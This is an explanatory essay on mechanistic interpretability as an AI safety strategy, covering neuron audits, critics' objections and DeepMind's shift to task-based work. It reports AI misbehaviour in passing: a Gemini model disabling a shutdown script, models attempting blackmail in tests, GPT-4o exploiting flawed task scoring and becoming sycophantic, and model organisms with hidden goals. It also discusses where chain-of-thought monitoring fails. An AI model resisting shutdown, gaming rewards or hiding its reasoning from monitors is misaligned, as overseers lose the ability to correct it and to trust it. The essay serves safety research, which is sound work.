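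These figures depend on two judgments by the auditor. The first is how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations adds related meanings. The second is whether an additional meaning is an offshoot of the neuron's main meaning or a separate one. Cammarata describes the audit as preliminary and the percentages as a rough guide, included because early readers wanted a number.

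Headlines compared two percentages for GPT-2 XL that measure different things. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the model's neurons, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

In 2023, GPT-4 was given texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word, and a program compared these predictions with the real activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activations for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of 307,200. This figure is probably higher because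 the threshold was lower.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons examined | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 |
| Tools | GPT-4 | Much stronger AI models |
| Question | Does a short explanation predict the activations? | Does the neuron have one main meaning? |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% |

The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the result by only about four percentage points either way. The change of question matters much more. Suppose a neuron is tested on 100 passages of text. Two are about the *Titanic* and activate it at 10, 48 are about other voyages and activate it at 3, and 50 don't activate it. An auditor who looks at the strongest activations will say that the neuron has one main meaning, the *Titanic*. But the best possible predictions from that explanation account for only 39% of the variation in the neuron's activation, because they miss the 48 weaker responses.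 The neuron would fail the 2023 test and pass the 2026 one, although nobody had learned anything new about it.

For the same reason, thezvi writes that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. The comparison also involves two different models. Some of the progress is real, since OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose with the ability of the explaining model and that GPT-4 still explained neurons worse than people did. Nobody has reported how the 2026 method scores on the 2023 test, which would show how much of the rise is real progress.

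### The technical paper and an outside check

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and tested what a neuron's activations do rather than how many meanings the neuron has.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" based on the computation each activation took part in. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers acknowledge that some are polysemantic.

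AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the team tested them in three ways:

- A judge model that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, the model recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
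- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The last test is the most convincing, because an explanation that a reader made up after the fact would be unlikely to pass it. The first is easier to pass than it sounds, since random text is rarely close to a neuron's subject. Even a description as vague as "ships" would separate most passages about the *Titanic* from random ones.

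None of these tests can show whether the discarded remainder matters, because loss is averaged over a large amount of ordinary text. If a behaviour occurs on one token in a million, and removing weak activations makes the loss there ten times higher, the average loss rises by about 0.0009%. A rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on the discarded activations without noticeably changing the published figure.

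Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, found partly independent support later that month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually means altering many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. This suggests that facts are spread across many neurons but can still be read.

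### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The number of meanings found in a neuron also depends on the method. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits each neuron's activity into separate conditions and groups those with similar meanings. In one layer of a Llama model, a version of this method produced about five groups per neuron. It might, for example, explain a neuron's response to statements about causes separately from its response to prepositions, whereas someone following Cammarata might look for a common origin.

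Cammarata accepts that the number depends on the threshold, but doubts that it matters much for interpretability, and thinks it is more important to ask why things share a neuron. That is a fair reply to someone who asks whether networks mix concepts at random. It is less useful to someone who wants to rule out danger, because the audit could count a rare harmful function as a small offshoot of a neuron's main function.

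Nanda's other objection is that combinations of neurons matter, as in the example of the pointed-object neuron and the sock neuron. Jacob Hilton, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that researchers need to explain circuits and not just single neurons. For example, two neurons, A and B, might feed into a third. In one network the third neuron fires when A and B both fire, and in another it fires when exactly one of them does. The correct labels for A and B are the same in both networks, yet the networks behave differently.

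Cammarata largely agrees that labels are not enough. In a passage that Ball quotes in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata describes neurons as a kind of control flow, in which what a neuron detects matters less than "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". Tigges and colleagues accordingly trace which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. But models also have attention, which moves information between words, and a running total that every layer reads and adds to. Even a full list of explained neurons would leave these out. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that neurons, attention and the running total will each need a different tool.

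Christopher Potts is concerned about rigour. Before this dispute, Potts had aired the complaint in *Methodological disaster zone* that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis. Cammarata first replied that the essay was a working hypothesis and that a technical paper would follow. That paper partly meets the concern, since it includes predictions, interventions and a comparison with random directions. However, its authors all wrote it for Goodfire, and a team that chooses both the method and the standard for success is not a substitute for an outside group that sets the test in advance.

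Specialists reacted to the essay more coolly than others did. Some OpenAI staff spoke of a major moment in scientific history, but a post that thezvi quotes lists Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine.

### A behaviour that depends on 20 neurons

If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each one, independently of the others, their chance of understanding all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A map that explains 90% of neurons would therefore fully explain only that share of such behaviours.

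| Chance of understanding each neuron | Chance of understanding all 20 | Chance of understanding all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Less than one in a billion |
| 98% | 67% | 2% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

Researchers may not need to understand all 20. With the same 90% chance for each, they have a 96% chance of understanding at least 16, which might be enough to notice that something is wrong. But to say that a behaviour is harmless, they would need to know that none of the ones they don't understand changes what the others do.

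Cammarata replies that the probabilities are not independent. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, because "any understanding you gain starts constraining the rest of the system". If researchers know what feeds into an unexplained neuron and what uses its output, few explanations will fit. If these constraints let them explain eight out of every ten neurons they would otherwise miss, the chance of understanding each neuron rises from 90% to 98%, and the chance of understanding all 20 rises from 12% to 67%. Cammarata concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. Someone who looks only for "deception" cannot check the answer against an understanding of the rest of the network, and may be looking for one thing where the network has many smaller ones.

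The reply is sound but incomplete, because the crossword comparison also counts against it. One wrong answer in a crossword can make several wrong answers around it look right, and a wrong label for a neuron could similarly mislead researchers about its neighbours.

The independence assumption can also fail if the unexplained neurons are all in the same places. Researchers could then understand up to 90% of the behaviours completely and the remaining 10% not at all. That is a much better average than 12%, but whole behaviours would still be unexplained, so researchers could not rule out danger in them. Nobody has published a measurement of how the unexplained neurons are distributed. Olah, quoted by Ball, has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

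### From a complete map to a safer model

Ordinary software shows that even a full and correct explanation of a system doesn't make it safe. Serious security flaws survive for years in code that anyone may read, because programmers who understand each instruction haven't thought of the input that makes the instructions combine badly. A complete map of a network would describe what it computes, but somebody would still have to work out what it will do in untried situations.

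Researchers would also need to decide which mechanisms are dangerous. To teach well, a model has to represent what a student believes, predict how the student will react to an explanation, and choose its words to change that belief. A model that deceives people needs the same abilities. Even a map of all the circuits involved would have to show what the model uses them for before anyone could call them harmful.

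No person could read a map with millions of entries, so AI agents would have to do it. At Goodfire, agents already write and test the descriptions. Developers would then rely on one set of models to certify another. An agent that misreads a few neurons at random would do little harm, but if it consistently overlooked a certain kind of mechanism, other agents of the same type would probably miss it too.

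Developers also need a way to fix the problems they find inside a network, and early attempts to use neurons for safety work have had mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons they chose by meaning steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. A developer who had planned to rely on unlearning could respond by adding another safeguard before release.

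A map of a network's neurons also goes out of date. Shone and Dunlap found that further training mostly reuses the functions that neurons already had, so researchers might only need to update the map when a developer adjusts a model. When a developer trains a model from scratch, its neurons are new, and researchers have to start explaining them again, perhaps with the same tools, while the developer is deciding whether to release it.

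## The case against interpretability as a safety strategy

Critics of interpretability as a safety strategy raise three different objections. Some think nobody could explain a large network in terms people can use. Others think researchers might manage it, but too late to affect decisions about dangerous systems. Still others think the same people and money would reduce risk more elsewhere. Critics often move between these objections within one essay, although someone who fully expects interpretability to succeed could still hold the third.

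In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie went through Nanda's longlist and rejected almost every entry. Segerie had steered many students into the field and come to regret it. The essay mostly argues that progress is slow or that there are better alternatives. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, goes further and doubts that anyone can achieve the field's most ambitious aim.

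### Whether people could use the explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) question mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks from the bottom up. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact and the whole has properties that a few parts would not have. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule of air. People also can't fully explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the identical one beside it.

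The core argument is that explanations lose detail as they get shorter. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills about a kilobyte, or a paragraph. The explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, somebody could probably build a far smaller model that did the same. Leaving out unusual cases makes an explanation shorter, but those cases are often the dangerous ones.

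This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation, but few researchers are trying to write one. In a comment under Segerie's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated how long a successful explanation would be. He assumed that human concepts could make it up to 1,000 times shorter than the model. At just one bit per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need an explanation of a billion bits. At 10 bits per word, that is 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. Nobody would read them all, but people could look up answers in them, perhaps with help from AI agents.

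Greenblatt also set a standard for success: for almost any randomly chosen part of the model, researchers should be able to account for 90% of the optimisation that went into it. Roughly, the explanation should be good enough to build a model that performs as well as one trained with 90% of the original's computing power. Older work fell far short of this. Greenblatt estimated that a celebrated account of the curve detectors in an image model, which explained about half of the model's performance by one measure, captured well under 10% of the optimisation, because small models trained with little computing power already achieve much of what large ones do.

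In 2023, Greenblatt could also complain that researchers explained only carefully chosen parts of a network. Cammarata's random sample of neurons and the interventions by Tigges and colleagues have since met part of Greenblatt's standard. But both cover only individual neurons, and the standard also requires researchers to put the parts together.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts disputes the claim that explanation is impossible. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. But a deterministic system can still be hard to predict. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, has simple rules, yet no general method can tell what every starting pattern will eventually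 do. The comparison with biology is more helpful, because some parts of a complex system can have simple explanations, even if it is hard to know beforehand which ones do. Sickle cell disease, for example, comes from a single changed amino acid in one protein.

Researchers may also find too many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations can fit a network's behaviour, even under strict causal tests. They can differ on which algorithm the network runs, or which parts of the network run it. This weakens Gao's argument that examining the mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that behaviour cannot. One response the paper discusses is to judge explanations by how useful they are for a stated goal. A developer doesn't need to know which explanation is right if all the surviving ones imply that a model will refuse a dangerous request.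 If some imply that it will comply, the developer knows to test that request next.

Supporters of interpretability acknowledge that it depends on an unproven assumption. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. Critics are rarely certain that the conjecture is false. In the online debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic calls current work very far from useful but adds that it is "hard to be very confident that a new field won't work".

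Researchers could test the compression argument by measuring how long a description must be to recover a fixed share of a model's performance, then repeating this for progressively larger models. If the description must grow as fast as the model, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about complete explanations. Cammarata found that one image model stayed readable at very different sizes. This is encouraging, but it concerns the readability of neurons, not the length of a full explanation.

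### A poor record and a short deadline

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. After more than a decade of work, they call its returns "roughly nonexistent". Their essay lists five disappointments:

- Feature visualisation creates images that strongly activate a neuron. The published ones often look clear, but typical ones are abstract and hard to connect to any human concept.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a decision. One test found that they barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so the maps probably didn't show what the model had learned.
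- A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. On a different dataset, it responded most strongly to other kinds.
- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- SAEs detected harmful intent in users' messages less well than a simple baseline, and in March 2025 DeepMind researchers said they were giving SAEs lower priority.

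DeepMind's own researchers reported two of these failures, which is a good sign about the field's honesty, though not about its usefulness. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, says the team spent the first half of 2024 improving scores for how well SAEs reconstruct a model and learned little from it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering as an alternative to reverse engineering. In this top-down approach, researchers find a pattern across many neurons that represents something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. The most prominent later success, the steering vector from the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is work of this kind, and the team did not need to trace a circuit to find it. This success is evidence that studying a model's internals is useful, but not that reverse engineering is.

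In a series of posts that began in 2023, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that interpretability researchers seldom produce tools that engineers can use. He also argued that people judge the field too kindly because they compare its methods with each other instead of with other ways of doing the same job.

Casper blamed this partly on the choice of problems. Researchers tended to study tasks so simple that a person could guess how the network did them, then used a lot of expert labour to confirm the guess. Developers use neural networks for tasks that nobody can solve with a simple program, so success on easy tasks may not carry over. Researchers also relied on attractive examples. Casper remarked that the cars looked more like pool tables in images meant to show that one neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bonnets. Three years later, Cammarata re-examined the neuron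 and found that pool tables do activate it.

Casper also questioned the evidence for circuits. Researchers have shown that deleting the right weights, even from an untrained network, can leave a smaller network that does a task. Finding parts that can do a task therefore doesn't prove that the whole network uses them. Gao's test of whether a circuit is sufficient has the same problem, unless researchers also show that the model loses the ability when they remove the circuit.

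In 2024, Casper ranked interpretability work on five levels: speculation, basic science, demonstrations on toy problems, engineering that competes with other methods, and a net benefit to safety. Casper thought the field had barely reached useful engineering. The best example was a 2023 study in which researchers found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a chess program, and taught them to expert players. That study also undercut Segerie's doubt that people could learn much that was new from a network's internals. Segerie had pointed out that Go players learn from watching programs play instead.

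Segerie based his claims about prediction and auditing on the tools of 2023, and the two claims have not held up equally well. He argued that interpretability explains surprises only after they happen. For example, researchers first learned from ordinary tests that models suddenly become able to continue repeated patterns, and only then linked the change to induction heads. Segerie thought reading new conference papers was a more useful way to learn what future systems will do. One commenter replied that nobody expects current tools to predict the future, but that better ones might. This leaves open whether better tools will arrive in time. Segerie's claim about prediction has held up fairly well, since the Sonnet 4.5 audit and similar successes concern models that already existed.

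The claim about auditing for deception has held up less well. Segerie relied on an eight-level scale of interpretability by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Only the two highest levels would help much against deceptive models, and Segerie placed the field at level two. In 2025, a commenter called this out of date and pointed to an OpenAI study of a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of its tasks. The main test found no misalignment in either this version or the original, but a feature that the researchers associated with a toxic persona was more active in the altered model. Examining the internals therefore revealed a warning sign that the behavioural test missed, although catching a model that actively hides its aims would be much harder.

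In a later review of the essay, Segerie wrote that some of its claims had become incorrect and that progress now seemed more feasible, mainly because of SAEs and representation engineering, but still stood by its view of what the safety community should prioritise. DeepMind's results make SAEs a weaker reason for that optimism.

The best evidence on whether interpretability will succeed in time comes from predictions with dates or probabilities. In 2024, Casper listed things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. The paper's score was the number of items it achieved minus the sum of those probabilities. It scored −0.74, so it achieved about three-quarters of an item less than Casper had expected. One score can't establish a trend, but many would show whether the field is moving faster or slower than informed people expect. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting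 most model problems by 2027 is another such test.

### Whether something else would do more good

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" does not refer to a single thing. Some researchers wanted interpretable models so that people would trust them, while others wanted to discover causes or check that decisions were fair. Lipton pointed out that if trust only means confidence that a model is accurate, an accurate model already deserves it and does not need to be interpretable.

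Interpretation becomes useful when a model's score doesn't fully measure what people care about. Lipton's example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in its data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care.

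Lipton also separated several meanings of a transparent model, including one in which a person can take in the whole model at once and another in which each part has an explanation that a person can understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly attack the hope of understanding a model at once, while Cammarata mainly defends the claim that its parts are understandable, so both could be right. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) complained that the field had "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". Safety researchers have since named many problems that interpretability could help with, including audits, monitoring and incident investigations. Lipton's criticism still applies to a paper that calls a model interpretable without specifying which of these problems that would help with.

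The philosopher Maya Krishnan took this further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions. Krishnan argued that by demanding interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook others. Sharkey and colleagues, who quote the argument, reply that a method does not always need to beat simpler ones to be worth pursuing. That is reasonable for young methods, but a developer choosing a safeguard today has less reason to accept a method that simpler ones outperform.

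Segerie applied similar reasoning to AI safety and found a more direct method than interpretability for most goals. Each of these methods has a gap that studying a model's internals might fill.

| Goal | Segerie's more direct method | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misaligned behaviour before release | Question the model and judge its answers | Behaviour that appears only when the model doesn't think it is in a test |
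| Overseeing a capable agent | Read its chain of thought | Reasoning that the agent doesn't write out |
| Showing that models could deceive people | Build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw | Whether a particular commercial model has the flaw |
| Helping rival developers cooperate | Work on governance and publish expert statements | Whether a rival's model is as safe as the rival says |
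| Training models to act for the right reasons | Supervise each step of their reasoning | Written steps that aren't the model's real reasons |

The argument about the chain of thought depended more on the models of 2023 than on interpretability tools. Segerie expected the first systems capable of planning a catastrophe to need to write out some of their reasoning. Fabien Roger had proposed a set of hypotheses along these lines and gave them a 20% chance of being true, while Segerie thought the chance was closer to 60%. Claude Mythos 5.2's improved ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning is evidence against relying on this expectation. Hubinger had already objected that a model need not write down its deception in a form people can read. Hubinger thinks detecting deception from a model's internals is very hard, but that the alternatives are even harder.

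Potts concedes more to the critics on safety than on anything else. Potts wrote in August 2025 that safety gains had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed it by changing its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had traced a circuit. If personally responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would have relied on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while also investing in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 later that year suggested that some tests were already failing.

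Segerie also thought it more urgent to define terms such as deception and misalignment than to look for them inside models. A commenter replied that looking inside models could help define them. Researchers disagree about why current models don't seem to be deceptive, and each explanation suggests a different plan for keeping them that way. Still, better tools than those of 2023 don't resolve Segerie's objection, because even a perfect description of how a network works wouldn't define deception.

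Segerie's last complaint was that interpretability attracted too many people. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety, were about interpretability, and interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as other technical ones. Ngo agreed with the complaint, but someone who had run the programme replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and another commenter thought interpretability was almost the only subject in which beginners could do productive work. The figures are also old and describe newcomers, so they are weak evidence of how experienced researchers divide their time now.

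The underlying argument is that the next researcher may do more good in another field, even if interpretability is the most promising one. Suppose, for illustration, that a field's chance of a useful breakthrough grows with the square root of the number of people in it. Reverse engineering has 150 researchers, and its chance is 0.04 × √150, or 49%. A neglected field has 10 researchers and is half as promising at any given size, so its chance is 0.02 × √10, or 6%. One more person adds about 0.16 percentage points in reverse engineering and 0.31 in the neglected field, so the newcomer does nearly twice as much good in the neglected field. The advantage disappears if the neglected field is only about a quarter as promising. It also disappears if the newcomer is much better at interpretability than at the alternative, an exception Segerie allowed for.

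A critic who compares methods one goal at a time may also overlook the benefits of having several goals. Suppose each of the six routes from understanding to safety, such as auditing and monitoring, has a 15% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%. If all six depend on the same unsolved problem and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 15%. An objection to one route therefore weakens the overall case much less than an objection to something all six need.

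Segerie's essay makes both kinds of objection. One researcher read it hoping for reasons not to start interpretability work and was mostly unpersuaded, because much of it criticized existing work or the plan to list every feature. The researcher instead planned to find a model's goal and replace it with a better one, an idea Segerie had called promising.

Rohin Shah, whose team at DeepMind worked on interpretability, replied that the work was mainly a bet on creating new abilities that other safety methods could use. For example, two models debating a question might check claims about each other's internal reasoning. After a harmful incident, investigators might find out whether the model had deceived people or lacked a relevant fact. Shah favoured testing methods on practical tasks over planning far ahead from such uses, because researchers who don't understand a model will fail at those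 tasks.

Shah also pointed out that several of Segerie's objections, including that interpretability could speed up AI progress, apply to almost any technical work on building aligned models. Segerie accepted that governance work seemed more important than most such research, and explained that he had written about interpretability because it was a comparatively narrow subject to practise writing on. Someone persuaded by the argument about priorities should therefore consider leaving technical research. Experiments can show whether a probe or a chain-of-thought monitor catches more harmful requests on the same budget, but judging whether a policy researcher prevents more harm than an interpretability researcher has to rely on judgment and forecasts.

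Nanda, whose list Segerie had attacked, has moved closer to the critics' view of what interpretability can achieve. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. The interview's summary describes a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression doesn't apply to this more modest aim, but the research must still do more good than the same researchers could have done elsewhere.

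## The case for partial understanding tied to safety tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looks for safety problems that an incomplete explanation can help solve. In a companion to its December 2025 post, it described the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Incriminating a model takes only enough evidence about one incident, while exonerating it would take a nearly complete explanation. If a model puts a security flaw into important code, for example, investigators want to know whether it was scheming or merely confused.

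The team thinks interpretability is good at finding the main causes of a behaviour but weak at giving a complete or precise account of it, so they avoid uses that depend on completeness. The drawback is that investigators need an incident to investigate, so they can't use this approach on misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

### Why the team changed direction

The team's main aim had been to reverse engineer networks, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes several obstacles that showed no sign of shrinking. SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained, and larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, so the unexplained part is more than noise. When researchers disable one component of a network, others often compensate, which hides what the disabled one did. Current models also write long chains of thought and use tools over many turns, whereas most interpretability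 methods study the calculation behind a single token. Some researchers have built networks that are readable by design, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for leading models.

The team concluded that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It attributes interpretability's successes to the readable structure and is willing to leave the rest unexplained. Cammarata's later work challenges this view, but Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 Nanda still doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete explanation.

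The change also happened because models had become more interesting to study. Safety researchers had long theorised about models that recognise tests or pursue aims of their own. By 2025, ordinary models showed signs of this, and researchers had become better at building model organisms. They could, for instance, train a model on invented documents to give it a hidden goal, then check whether an investigator found the goal.

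The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. Suppose that replacing a model's activations with one SAE's reconstruction lowers the model's performance by 10%, and that a better SAE lowers it by 8%. Nobody could say what the better SAE would let a safety researcher do that the other would not. Testing SAEs on practical tasks was more informative because it showed where they helped and where simpler methods did better.

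DeepMind's team calls reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't ask everyone to stop, but it wants people to judge that bet by what the results make possible. In an appendix, the team answers the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?" and explains that it gave up on complete reverse engineering, but not on making advanced AI go well.

### From a safety goal to a test

A focused project starts with what the team calls a theory of change. The researchers use it to derive a North Star, a goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for very capable AI. Because a North Star usually concerns future models, they choose a proxy task to attempt on current ones. The team considers a proxy task good if success would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the North Star.

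| | Finding hidden goals | Controlling what training teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of impact | Developers need to catch a model that schemes against them | Developers could make models safer if they had more control over what further training teaches |
| North Star | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Keep a model from relying on a misleading cue that nobody can remove from the data |
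| Proxy task | Give a model organism a known goal, and ask researchers who don't know the goal to find it | Put the cue in every training example, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |
| How the task could mislead | The researchers had a collection of documents that included those that planted the goal, so a good search could succeed without insight into the model | The researchers know the cue in advance, and developers of a real system may not |

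Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on the project about misleading cues under the team's supervision. Several of their ideas failed before they found that they could remove the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, and using probes and steering vectors. Researchers can also make a model start its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. They should develop a new method only when the standard ones have failed on the proxy task. Every extra component adds settings to adjust and places for bugs, and developers are unlikely to adopt a complicated tool. When a Gemini model disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the chain of thought and changed the prompt, then stopped because this was enough to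 explain the behaviour.

Researchers using this method can also start from curiosity, without a proxy task. They choose a setting where discoveries are likely to matter, such as reasoning models or real cases of misbehaviour, and explore it for a fixed period. DeepMind's team aims for two weeks and asks every few days what the main idea is. When the time is up, researchers look for an objective task that their insight helps with. If they can't find one, they move on or extend the period once.

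The check should make sense to someone who doesn't accept interpretability's own concepts. Finding a feature that seems to represent evaluation awareness and has some effect inside the model is weak evidence. Showing that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail is better evidence, because someone who doubts that features exist can still count the blackmail attempts.

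### What reasoning training teaches a model

One of the team's examples of curiosity-driven work is a project it supervised by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin. The two researchers wanted to know what a base model, which has only learned to continue text, learns when developers train it to think at length before answering, turning it into a reasoning model.

They first had the reasoning model and the base model predict each next token in the same text, which the reasoning model had written. They measured how far apart the predictions were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible tokens *x* of *p(x)* log(*p(x)*/*q(x)*). Here *p(x)* is the probability the reasoning model gives *x*, and *q(x)* is the probability the base model gives it.

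Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 60% chance and "So" a 40% chance, while the base model gives them 5% and 95%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.1. If one model gave the two words 50% and 50% and the other gave them 45% and 55%, the divergence would be about 0.005.

The base model and the reasoning model agreed almost everywhere. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the reasoning model went back to reconsider a step. But when the base model received the text up to and including "Wait", it was decent at reconsidering too. This suggested that the base model could already reconsider steps but didn't do it at the right times. Timing is difficult because a model can get stuck if it reconsiders too rarely and go in circles if it reconsiders too often.

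The researchers looked for an objective task only after forming this hypothesis. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model occasionally used a steering vector to prompt it to reconsider. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

In the final paper, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, extended the idea from reconsidering to a whole set of reasoning steps:

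1. They trained a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. With only 5 to 15 entries in the dictionary, it sorted sentences into broad types of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each type, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model to take that kind of step.
3. The base model then solved problems while the reasoning model followed along. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the SAE identified the type of step the reasoning model was taking, and the researchers' program added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

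They scored each hybrid by how much of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model it closed. If the base model solves 50% of the problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 73%, the hybrid has closed 23 of the 30 points, or 77% of the gap. They tested nine pairs of models on mathematics problems.

The results depended on how developers had trained the reasoning model. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average, although the researchers steered only around 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained by distillation, which means imitating another model's written reasoning, the hybrids recovered only 11%. The hybrid for a model trained by distillation and then reinforcement learning recovered about 20%. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly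 teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

The reasoning model gives the hybrid a lot of help by marking every place where the two disagree. That help alone can't explain the 76%, because the hybrids of distilled models got the same help and still did poorly. A more serious weakness is that all four models trained with reinforcement learning belong to one family, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four distilled models belong to another. Another difference between the families might account for part of the result.

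The objective task was useful here because it limited the original claim. Google DeepMind's companion post had summarised the work as a finding about reasoning models in general, and the observation about "Wait" would have supported that summary. The task scores support the general claim for one training method and count against it for the other.

The connection to safety is looser. DeepMind's team argues that it doesn't need to be closer, because reasoning models are important enough that any understanding of them may help. In their abstract, Venhoff and colleagues mention one use, developing reasoning models more efficiently, which would make models more capable but not necessarily safer.

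### Curiosity first

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives objective tasks a smaller role, according to his account in the DeepMind researchers' post. The team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and anything else that might help until it understands it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

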